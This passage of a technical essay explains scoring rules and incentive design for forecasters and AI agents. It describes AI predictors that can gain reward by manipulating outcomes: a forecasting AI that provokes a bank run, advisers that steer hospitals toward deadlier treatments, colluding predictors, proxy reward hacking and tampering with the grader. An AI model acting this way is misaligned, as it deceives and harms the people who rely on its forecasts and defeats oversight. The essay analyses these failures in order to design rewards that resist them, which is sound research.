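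Ban proves generally that when Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again, her best first report is the one that minimizes Bob's expected reward. That report is only sometimes truthful. Bob is honest because he reports only once, and Alice is honest in her last report, when she knows everything that either of them knew. Since the final forecast is therefore the same whatever Alice first reports, so is the total that the two of them earn, and she can increase her own share only by reducing Bob's.

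### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, measure the value of a piece of information by how much it raises the expected score of an honest forecast. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for predicting rain. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close, and you need both to know how close they are.

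Forecasters do better to report first when their information is a substitute for other people's, because each earlier report makes it less valuable, and to wait when it is a complement. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one toss of a different coin, both coins land heads 60% of the time, and they are forecasting whether the two tosses differ. The probability is 0.48 before either toss is seen, and 0.4 or 0.6 after seeing one. Under the Brier score, the first person to report honestly improves the forecast by 0.0096 on average, and the second improves it by 0.24. Alice would therefore earn 25 times as much by letting Bob report first.

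Chen and Waggoner prove that if all the information consists of strict substitutes, traders reveal it at the first opportunity in every equilibrium. If it consists of strict complements, they wait as long as possible. The strict definitions also cover hints and partly random reports, since a trader might reveal only some of what they know. When the information doesn't consist of strict substitutes, prompt honesty by everyone isn't an equilibrium for at least one order of reporting.

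The scoring rule can determine which case applies. Chen and Waggoner consider an event with a 90% chance of happening and two signals, each correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows how much each signal adds to the expected score.

| | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Brier score | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Under the logarithmic score, the signals are substitutes, meaning that each adds less to the expected score once the other is known. This is always true of signals whose errors are independent given the outcome. Under the Brier score, however, it is better to report second. One unfavorable signal lowers the probability from 90% to 69%, and a second lowers it to 36%, so the second can change the forecast more than the first.

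Chen and Waggoner show that we can't always design a scoring rule that turns information into substitutes. The two coins, for example, are complements under every proper rule.

### Which rules keep Alice honest?

Ban works out the answer for signals with normally distributed errors. In this case, the correlation $\rho$ between Alice's errors and Bob's alone describes how the signals depend on each other. Taking logarithms extends the results to lognormal signals, a common model of stock prices.

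Under the logarithmic score, Alice reports honestly and promptly unless the correlation is too strong, with limits that depend on whose signal is better. If there is no other information and Alice's errors are typically half the size of Bob's, the correlation must lie between −0.37 and 0.5. If her errors are twice the size of Bob's, it must lie between −0.59 and 0.84. If their errors are equally large, it can be anything from −0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

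Strong correlation between the errors is a problem because someone with both signals can cancel the errors out. If Bob's error is always exactly twice Alice's, doubling her signal and subtracting his gives the true value. The two signals together are worth far more than either alone, as in the example with $x+\varepsilon$ and $x-\varepsilon$.

Under the quadratic score, the version of the Brier score for continuous outcomes, Alice is never honest at first, whatever the correlation. If Alice and Bob have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 and nobody knows anything else, an honest Alice earns 0.28 on average. If she reports a wildly false value, she first earns −0.28. Bob trusts her and averages the false value with his own, so his forecast is narrower than hers and completely wrong. Alice then replaces his forecast with the correct one and earns 0.80, for a total of 0.52.

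This works because the quadratic score limits the penalty for the first lie. Under the logarithmic score, shifting the first report by $c$ lowers Alice's score by $c^2/2$ in this example, and correcting Bob's mistake raises it by only $c^2/4$.

These results assume that Bob believes whatever Alice says. They show that honesty can't be an equilibrium, because Alice would gain by deviating from it. They don't imply that real markets will be full of absurd forecasts, because if Bob knew Alice's incentives, he wouldn't believe everything she said.

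### Three remedies

Ban proposes three ways to make the reward strategy-proof, meaning that honesty stays optimal even when the agent considers later consequences.

Under group prediction, everyone receives the score of the final forecast. Nobody gains by misleading the others, but nobody has a reason to hurry either. People who know nothing earn as much as the experts, so the sponsor's cost grows with every person who joins.

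Another remedy pays each person the lowest reward that any of their reports earned. A second report can then never raise a person's pay, so everyone reports once, honestly. But they have to work out the best time to report, and anything they learn afterward stays private. The organizer must also prevent people from reporting again under another name.

The remedy that Ban recommends is discounting. It multiplies each score by a weight $k(t)$ that falls over time, so that replacing a forecast $r'$ made at time $t'$ with a forecast $r$ at time $t$ earns

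$$k(t)\,S(r,y) - k(t')\,S(r',y).$$

The scores must never be positive, as with the Brier score for yes-or-no events. Alice's first report now counts for more than anything she could gain later from Bob's ignorance. In the coin example, Alice doesn't gain by staying silent or lying if Bob's report carries less than 1/25 the weight of hers.

| Reward | Honest | Reveals everything | Prompt | Limited cost |
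|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule | no | yes | no | yes |
| Group prediction | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lowest reward only | yes | no | no | yes |
| Discounting | yes | yes | yes | yes |

How steep the discount must be depends on the correlation. For equally good normal signals, the logarithmic score and no other information, Ban's formula simplifies to a ratio between early and late weights of at least

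$$\frac{1}{2(1+\rho)}.$$

At a correlation of −0.5 the ratio is 1, so no discount is necessary. The ratio rises to 5 at −0.9 and 50 at −0.99. At −1 it is infinite, because the two signals together reveal the exact value and the reward for announcing it has no limit. In Ban's normal and lognormal settings, discounting therefore fails only under perfect correlation.

The organizer rarely knows the correlation and has to guess. A very steep discount is safe in theory, but it leaves little reward for reporting late news. Ban suggests reducing the weight with each report instead of each day, since deception is most tempting just after a public shock, when everyone rushes to update and holds closely related information. The organizer could later restore the full weight at random, unannounced times. Ban admits that some of this advice is speculative. Discounting also slightly rewards people who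 merely repeat the current forecast, because a negative score counts less against them at a lower weight.

### Targets with deadlines

Many rewards depend on a total that builds up over time. Suppose an agent receives a bonus for producing 100 units in ten periods. If it has 100 after seven periods, further work earns nothing, so it stops.

Near the deadline, the agent's behavior depends on how many more units it needs. Suppose one period remains and the agent can either work steadily, which adds 10 units, or try something risky, which has a 30% chance of adding 20 units and otherwise adds none. The risky choice adds 6 units on average.

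| Units so far | Chance of bonus, steady | Chance of bonus, risky | Best choice if work is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 0% | Stop |
| 85 | 0% | 30% | Gamble |
| 92 | 100% | 30% | Work steadily |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | Stop |

A bonus for reaching a total Brier reward of −1 over ten questions can also lead a forecaster to exaggerate, as a contest can. Suppose the total is −0.95 after nine questions, and the forecaster gives the last event a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 honestly earns at best −0.09, which brings the total to −1.04 and misses the target. Reporting 0.78 reaches the target if the event happens.

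### The case for linear pay

A reward of a fixed amount per unit avoids these problems, since the next unit is worth the same whatever the total. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) shows that such a linear reward is optimal under certain conditions. In its continuous-time model, the agent controls the average growth of one or more accounts, such as revenue or costs, which also undergo frequent small random changes. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so its dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it has already earned.

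Under this assumption, the agent faces the same problem at every moment. Past luck changes neither its attitude to risk nor what its effort achieves, so there is no reason to vary the incentive over time, and a constant incentive adds up to linear pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general interpretation, that an agent with many possible strategies can exploit any complicated rule by watching the accounts and adjusting its behavior as it goes.

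The problem then becomes as simple as one with a single decision. Suppose an effort of $a$ produces $a$ units on average, with variance $\sigma^2$, and costs the agent $a^2/2$. If the agent receives a share $b$ of the output, it chooses $a=b$. With risk aversion $r$, the uncertainty in its pay costs it $rb^2\sigma^2/2$. The total benefit is $b - b^2/2 - rb^2\sigma^2/2$, which is largest at

$$b=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2}.$$

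An agent that doesn't mind risk should receive the full value of each extra unit, and a more cautious one should receive less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that linear contracts are optimal relies on strong assumptions about risk aversion, normal noise and continuous time. *Incentives Between Firms and Within* notes that in the classic model, where the agent acts only once, the best contract is linear only in very special cases. Edmans and Gabaix later obtained similarly simple contracts without Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions.

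Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. If the agent has access to every kind of fair gamble and insurance, proportional pay costs no more than any other pay that induces the same effort. With the 100-unit bonus, for example, an agent with 50 units can bet them all at double or nothing and win the bonus half the time. An agent with 20 units can take a fair bet that reaches 100 one time in five. In both cases the expected payment is 1% of the bonus per unit, the same as under proportional pay up to 100 units. The threshold therefore saves the employer nothing and also leads the agent to gamble. Diamond notes that the argument needs the agent to have a full range of choices, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can only work more or less hard.

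### Investment records that traders can game

Fund managers are commonly judged by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. It has no target or deadline, but past results still affect what a manager should do next. The manager can take less risk after a lucky start, to protect the high average, and more risk after an unlucky one, so that the better months later outweigh the bad ones.

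Suppose a market gains 4.5% or loses 3.5% each month with equal probability, and the safe asset earns nothing. A manager with no special knowledge has to complete a five-year record. The market rises in 18 of the first 30 months if the manager is lucky, and in only 12 if unlucky. For simplicity, assume it rises in exactly half of the remaining months. The manager can stay fully invested or change the share of the fund in the market, borrowing if necessary.

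| First half | Share in the market afterward | Sharpe ratio (monthly) | Manipulation-proof measure (yearly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 100% | 0.226 | 7.9% |
| Lucky | 40% | 0.246 | 7.3% |
| Unlucky | 100% | 0.025 | −1.6% |
| Unlucky | 200% | 0.055 | −2.9% |

Changing the share raises the Sharpe ratio in both cases, by about a fifth on average, although the manager knows nothing about the market. Managers can also raise the ratio with options, and *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategies that raise it the most.

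The last column of the table uses a measure that the same four researchers (William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch) proposed in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that gaming can substantially improve popular measures even when trading is expensive. Their alternative is based on an average over the return history. If $x_t$ is the return in month $t$ relative to the safe asset, the yearly figure is

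$$\frac{12}{1-\rho}\,\log\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+x_t)^{1-\rho}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is a chosen level of risk aversion (3 in the table), not a correlation. The result is the steady yearly return above the safe asset that would be as good as the actual record.

This measure resists gaming for the same reason that a sum of proper scores does. Each month adds its own term, and the terms from the first half are fixed by the time the second half begins, so the best investment for the remaining months is the same whether the first half went well or badly. The Sharpe ratio lacks this property because its average and standard deviation combine returns from all the months.

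The formula also penalizes large losses heavily. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* explains that gaming the usual measures generally means taking risks that the standard deviation doesn't reflect, such as a small chance of a very large loss.

A pay scheme can still be gamed even if it uses a sound performance measure. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without any skill can game every pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one with delayed payments or penalties. Suppose a manager makes a fair bet each year that has a 4% chance of losing everything and otherwise gains about 4.2%. The manager has an 82% chance of five good years in a row, which would look excellent on any measure. The manipulation-proof measure falls to minus infinity in the other 18% of cases, so the bet doesn't raise its average, but no investor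 can collect an infinite penalty from the manager.

### Rewards along the way

An agent with a long task may need rewards before the end, since it could otherwise try for a very long time without succeeding. Developers therefore add rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for making progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

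Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identify the intermediate rewards that avoid this. One first gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can represent how close the agent is to finishing. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The agent gains when the potential rises and has to give the gain back when it falls.

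The discounted sum of these extra rewards over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't change its starting state, so the extra rewards add the same amount to every strategy's total and don't change which strategy is best.

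Suppose a robot starts three steps from its charger and earns 10 for reaching it, with $\gamma = 0.99$. One developer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the charger. Another uses a potential equal to minus the distance to the charger. The table compares the discounted rewards for going straight to the charger and for stepping back and forth forever.

| Behavior | Reward for charging | 1 per step closer | Potential-based reward |
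|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the charger | 9.80 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Steps back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 3.00 |

With a reward of 1 per step closer, the robot does best by never charging. With the potential, both behaviors earn exactly 3.00 extra, so only the reward for charging matters. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn some potential-based reward, although people sometimes say it earns none. Here the robot earns 1.02 for stepping closer and loses 0.97 for stepping back, so it gains a little each time. But looping forever never earns more potential-based reward in total than any other strategy does.

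Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other formula for adding rewards to moves between situations makes a worse strategy optimal in some task. A developer who knows a particular task well may still find a different formula that works for it.

The guarantee requires every situation in which a task can end to have a potential of zero, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Otherwise the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent may prefer an ending with a high potential to one that completes the task. The potential can change during training without affecting the guarantee, so a developer can improve a poor first guess. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for converting arbitrary extra rewards into this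 form can change the best strategy.

The market scoring rule has the same structure, since it rewards each report by the change in score from the previous one, and the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added. If one forecaster made all the reports, its total would be the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, so it would gain nothing from misleading reports in between. Alice can gain by lying only because Bob receives part of the total.

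## What if the agent can influence the outcome?

The proofs that honest reporting maximizes an agent's expected score assume that the report doesn't affect the event's probability. But a forecast of high inflation can change what people buy, and a forecast of a fuel shortage can send drivers to the pumps. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts.

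Once the agent has reported $q$, the event has probability $f(q)$. A report is a fixed point if $f(q)=q$, meaning that it is accurate once the agent has made it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on such a report when making decisions.

### Why predictable worlds earn more

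Suppose 0.4 and 0.05 are both fixed points for the same event. An agent that reports 0.4 has an expected Brier reward of −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, while one that reports 0.05 has an expected reward of −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. Both reports are honest, but the agent gets a higher expected reward by making the event very unlikely. If the fixed points were 0.6 and 0.95, it would get a higher expected reward by making the event almost certain, even if the event were a disaster.

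This is because, under every strictly proper rule, the expected reward for an honest report is a convex function of the probability, so it is highest at one end of any range. The fixed point with the highest expected reward is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability. Under the Brier score, it is the one farthest from one half.

An extra reward that depends only on the outcome changes the agent's best report when the agent can influence that outcome, but not otherwise. If the agent gets an extra 1 whenever the event happens, an honest report of $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so the agent prefers 0.4, which earns 0.16, to 0.05, which earns 0.0025. A designer can therefore choose whether the agent prefers the event to be more or less likely, but can't make it indifferent, because a strictly convex curve has no flat stretch.

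### When honesty is not the best report

The agent may also do better with a report that isn't a fixed point at all. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

$$f(q) = q - \tfrac32\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9),$$

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows what the AI can expect under the Brier score.

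| Report | Chance of a run | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8% | −0.078 |
| 0.10 | 10% | −0.090 |
| 0.60 | 60% | −0.240 |
| 0.90 | 90% | −0.090 |
| 1.00 | 95% | −0.054 |

The AI scores best by predicting a run with certainty, which makes a run about 95% likely, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate. Under the logarithmic score, certainty would risk an infinite penalty, so the AI's best forecast is about 97%, which still makes a run about 94% likely.

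The convex curve $G$ also shows how far the best report is from the truth. With influence, the expected reward is $G(q)+G'(q)\,(f(q)-q)$. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative there must be zero, which gives

$$q-f(q) = f'(q)\,\frac{G'(q)}{G''(q)}.$$

Here $f'$ is the strength of the agent's influence. $G'$ equals $S(q,1)-S(q,0)$, which is how much more the agent scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, and $G''$ measures how heavily the rule penalizes small misreports. An agent therefore misreports when it can influence the event and has a stake in it. Under the Brier score, the gap is $f'(q)\,(q-\tfrac12)$.

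Suppose a fuel shortage has a 70% chance if the agent forecasts 70%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a constant fraction of a point. Then 70% is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that equals the chance it produces. It earns −0.21 on average, whatever the fraction is.

| Rise in the chance per point of forecast | Best report | Chance of a shortage | Gap (points) | Expected reward |
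|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 71.3% | 5.3 | −0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 74.5% | 10.5 | −0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 82.0% | 18.0 | −0.180 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 94.0% | 6.0 | −0.060 |

The gap shrinks again when the influence is very strong, because the shortage then nearly catches up with the exaggerated forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. These situations are not rare. For an influence drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being a fixed point.

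They also show that for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most half the strength of the influence. A strength of 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, and at that strength the best report is at most 12.5 points from the fixed point. In their simulations with linear influence, the worst cases reached these bounds for strengths up to 0.5.

They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 randomly generated kinds of influence, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The simulations were simple, and real influence may be weaker or stronger, but the results suggest that the errors can be too large to ignore.

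### Can a better formula fix this?

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the gap as small as they want by keeping $G'/G''$ small everywhere. An exponential curve with $G'(q)=e^{kq}$ keeps this ratio at $1/k$. If the influence is at most 0.2, setting $k=20$ limits the gap to 1 percentage point.

However, the penalties become very uneven. With $k=20$, the rule penalizes a small misreport about 28 times as much at a belief of 2/3 as at a belief of 1/2. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The agent also still strongly prefers some fixed points to others.

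Even this remedy is unavailable with three or more outcomes. Every proper rule then leaves some error, and when the agent's influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

Another approach is to train the agent so that it never gains from its influence. After each forecast, the trainer observes the outcomes, treats their probability as fixed, and fits the next forecast to that probability. In the shortage example with an influence of 0.2, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.66, then 0.692, then 0.698, approaching 0.7. In the bank example, the same procedure ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. The final forecast is honest, and nobody has optimized which fixed point it reaches, but an unlucky starting forecast may still lead to a bank run.

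Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. Training that ignores this influence therefore moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that takes the influence into account gets its best expected Brier score, −0.13, by reporting exactly 70%. These patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

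Training on past data doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, since the past is fixed. Hudson argues that such behavior could still arise if a model searches for the predictions with the best expected score, if developers or markets select the models that score best in use, or if what a model learned in training carries over to settings where it does have influence. This matters for proposals to make powerful AI systems safer by limiting them to answering questions, because their answers could still change the world.

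### Advice about actions

One way to remove the influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital asks for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it, then chooses. Neither risk depends on the forecasts, but the hospital can observe the result of only the option it chooses. An adviser can therefore lie about the other option without penalty.

If the adviser honestly reports a 20% risk of death with care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the adviser's expected Brier reward is −0.16. If it claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the expected reward is −0.09. The lie raises the expected reward by 0.07 because a 90% risk is closer to certainty than a 20% risk, which makes the outcome easier to predict, but 70 more patients in every 100 die on average.

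Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decision maker chooses without randomness, no score makes it strictly best to forecast honestly for every action, because forecasts for untaken actions never affect the reward. If the decision maker picks whichever action looks best, a score that treats all outcomes alike can't even guarantee that it picks the best one.

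A score that treats outcomes differently can do better. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss one that Othman and Sandholm found for actions that either succeed or fail. An adviser that reports a success probability of $q$ earns $2q-q^2$ if the action succeeds and $-q^2$ if it fails. This is the RLCR formula, so an honest report of $p$ again earns $p^2$ on average. The adviser therefore earns the most on average when the hospital chooses the action with the best chance of success. If success means survival, the expected reward is 0.64 for extra care and 0.01 for none.

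### Choosing at random

The decision maker can also give every action some chance of being chosen, so that every forecast affects the adviser's expected score. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper score then always exists. One such score, which they developed with other colleagues, divides the score for the chosen action's forecast by the probability of choosing that action. The forecast for an action with a 1% chance is scored only once in 100 times on average, but its score is multiplied by 100, so its expected contribution is the same as if it were always scored. In the hospital, an honest adviser expects a score of −0.16 − 0.09 = −0.25 whichever option the hospital favors, and lying about either option lowers that expected score.

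But the hospital must then withhold effective care from 1% of patients, which causes 7 extra deaths per 1,000. The rewards also vary widely. A forecast of a 90% risk of death for an untreated patient earns −1 if the patient dies and −81 if the patient survives. Withholding care less often saves lives but makes the rewards vary even more, so an AI system would need more training data. Hudson adds that people often can't credibly promise to take a terrible action if a random draw selects it. An adviser that doesn't believe the promise has no reason to be honest about that action.

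### Giving the adviser a share

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what a decision maker who doesn't choose actions at random can learn from a single adviser. They show that, apart from borderline cases, a reward makes honest advice optimal only if it amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's payoff.

The success score above is an example. Suppose a share pays 1 if the patient survives, and the price per share always equals the number of shares the adviser already holds. Buying $q$ shares then costs $q^2/2$. If the patient's chance of survival is $p$, the adviser expects a profit of $pq-q^2/2$, which is largest at $q=p$. The number of shares the adviser buys therefore reveals the chance of survival. The expected profit is then $p^2/2$, which increases with $p$, so the adviser has a reason to recommend the best treatment. The success score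 is twice the adviser's profit.

With more than two outcomes, the decision maker can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected payoff, but not an honest report of the rest of the probability distribution. For example, an adviser can't have a strict incentive to reveal whether the project it recommends pays 50 for certain or pays either 0 or 100 with equal probability. If the adviser earned a higher reward for predicting such details accurately, it would favor projects whose details are easy to predict. Suppose the best project has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one has a single certain outcome. One version of the Brier score gives an honest adviser 0.1 for recommending the best project and 1 for recommending the bad one.

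Similar limits apply when there are several advisers, any of whom might have information that changes the decision. The decision maker can't let any of them profit if the project fails, which rules out letting them bet against it. For honesty to be strictly optimal, even an adviser whose information turns out to be useless must expect some pay.

Shares require the decision maker to put a value on the outcome. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that some outcomes could change their values or their ability to report them. The decision maker only has to judge the outcome that occurs, not list all their values in advance. But an adviser with a share gains from anything that makes this judgment more favorable, including deception.

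### Two predictors in competition

Hudson instead proposes asking at least two predictors for forecasts about every action. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast, and then chooses the action that looks best.

With two predictors and the Brier score, suppose the chosen action has a true probability of $p$ and the predictors report $q_1$ and $q_2$. The first one's expected reward is

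$$(q_2-p)^2-(q_1-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$, which made predictable worlds attractive, appears in both scores and cancels. If both predictors are honest, each expects zero whichever action the decision maker takes.

Suppose both predictors tell the hospital that the risk with extra care is 95%. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital believes the better forecast and provides the care, and the honest predictor gains 0.75², or about 0.56, from its rival. Suppose instead that one predictor claims the risk without care is 5%, so the hospital withholds the care. A rival that truthfully reports 90% gains 0.85², or about 0.72.

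Hudson proves that if all predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor is honest about that action. The decision maker doesn't have to randomize, and the score doesn't require anyone to assign values to outcomes. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve this result. Forecasts for untaken actions may still be wrong, but if the error is very large, a rival could exploit it with a slightly exaggerated forecast that gets the action chosen. To get honest forecasts for several actions, the decision maker can choose at random among only the acceptable actions.

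A predictor can still influence the outcome if the actions are described vaguely. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can influence which dish they choose. More detailed descriptions make the list of actions longer, so Hudson shows how to search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained with an ordinary score that rewarded influence became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and the payoff both kept rising. The zero-sum score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly,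 it did so faster than removing the reward for influence. The main experiments didn't test the theorem's claim about choices without randomness, because the simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen.

### Collusion and unequal information

Under a zero-sum score, two predictors that always tell the same lie each receive zero, as they would for telling the truth, so the pair has no joint incentive to be honest. Each predictor can gain by being honest while the other lies, but two copies of one model that expect to give identical answers might not see that as possible. Colluding can't raise their total reward, which is always zero, but they could use the lie to pursue some other goal.

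Cooperation among predictors can sometimes prevent dishonest forecasts. If the decision maker averages the forecasts instead of believing the most favorable one, three or more predictors can settle on a shared lie that none of them can correct alone. An earlier version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that these lies don't hold if groups of predictors can change their reports together, because all but one of them can coordinate to gain at the expense of the one still lying.

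Unequal information is the more serious gap in the theory. Suppose both predictors know that treatment A has a 20% risk of death. The first also knows that treatment B has a 25% risk, but the second believes B's risk is 50%. If the first predictor is honest, the hospital chooses A and both receive zero. If it reports 19% for B, it steers the hospital to the worse treatment. It then expects to receive 0.25² − 0.06², or about 0.06, because even its false report is closer to B's true risk than its rival's estimate.

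Hudson acknowledges that the theorem assumes equal information and suggests that this matters less when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments with slightly different forecasts showed no dishonesty, but we can't infer from them what would happen if one predictor were consistently better informed.

### Rewards for agents that act

An agent that carries out tasks is supposed to change outcomes, so the designer can't aim to remove its influence. The reward instead has to be judged by whether it ranks the agent's behavior the same way the designer's true goal does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if switching policies never raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

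This is a very demanding condition. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions:

| Behavior | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 5 | 9 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | 6 | 6 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly. But switching from the mixture to B raises the proxy reward from 6 to 9 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 5, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy would avoid every such reversal only if it placed B exactly halfway between A and C, as the true reward does.

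Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some change always raises one and lowers the other. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward.

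The condition may be stricter than a developer needs. In the table, an agent that fully maximizes the proxy chooses A, which is also truly best. The reversal matters only if training stops partway or A is unavailable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) relax the condition in *Correlated Proxies*. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and they count it as hacking when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward worse than under that policy. Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure changes in both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

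$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Bigl(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the ordinary one. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1 if $\chi^2$ is 4. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the true reward may have fallen by 0.5. Limiting the departure from ordinary behavior thus makes an imperfect proxy usable, but it also rules out some good policies that look very different from the ordinary one.

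### When the agent can reach the grader

Every score depends on a recorded outcome, and no scoring formula can prevent tampering if the agent is able to alter that record. For example, an agent forecasting rain could pour water into the rain gauge. For an event with probability $p$, tampering gains $p(1-p)$ on average over honest forecasting under the Brier score, so the incentive to tamper is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain.

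The other remedies have the same weakness. An adviser with a share in the payoff gains by inflating the recorded payoff, and a predictor in a zero-sum contest can win by making the record match its own forecast rather than its rival's. Developers have to secure the grader and its records against tampering by the agent, whichever formula they choose.
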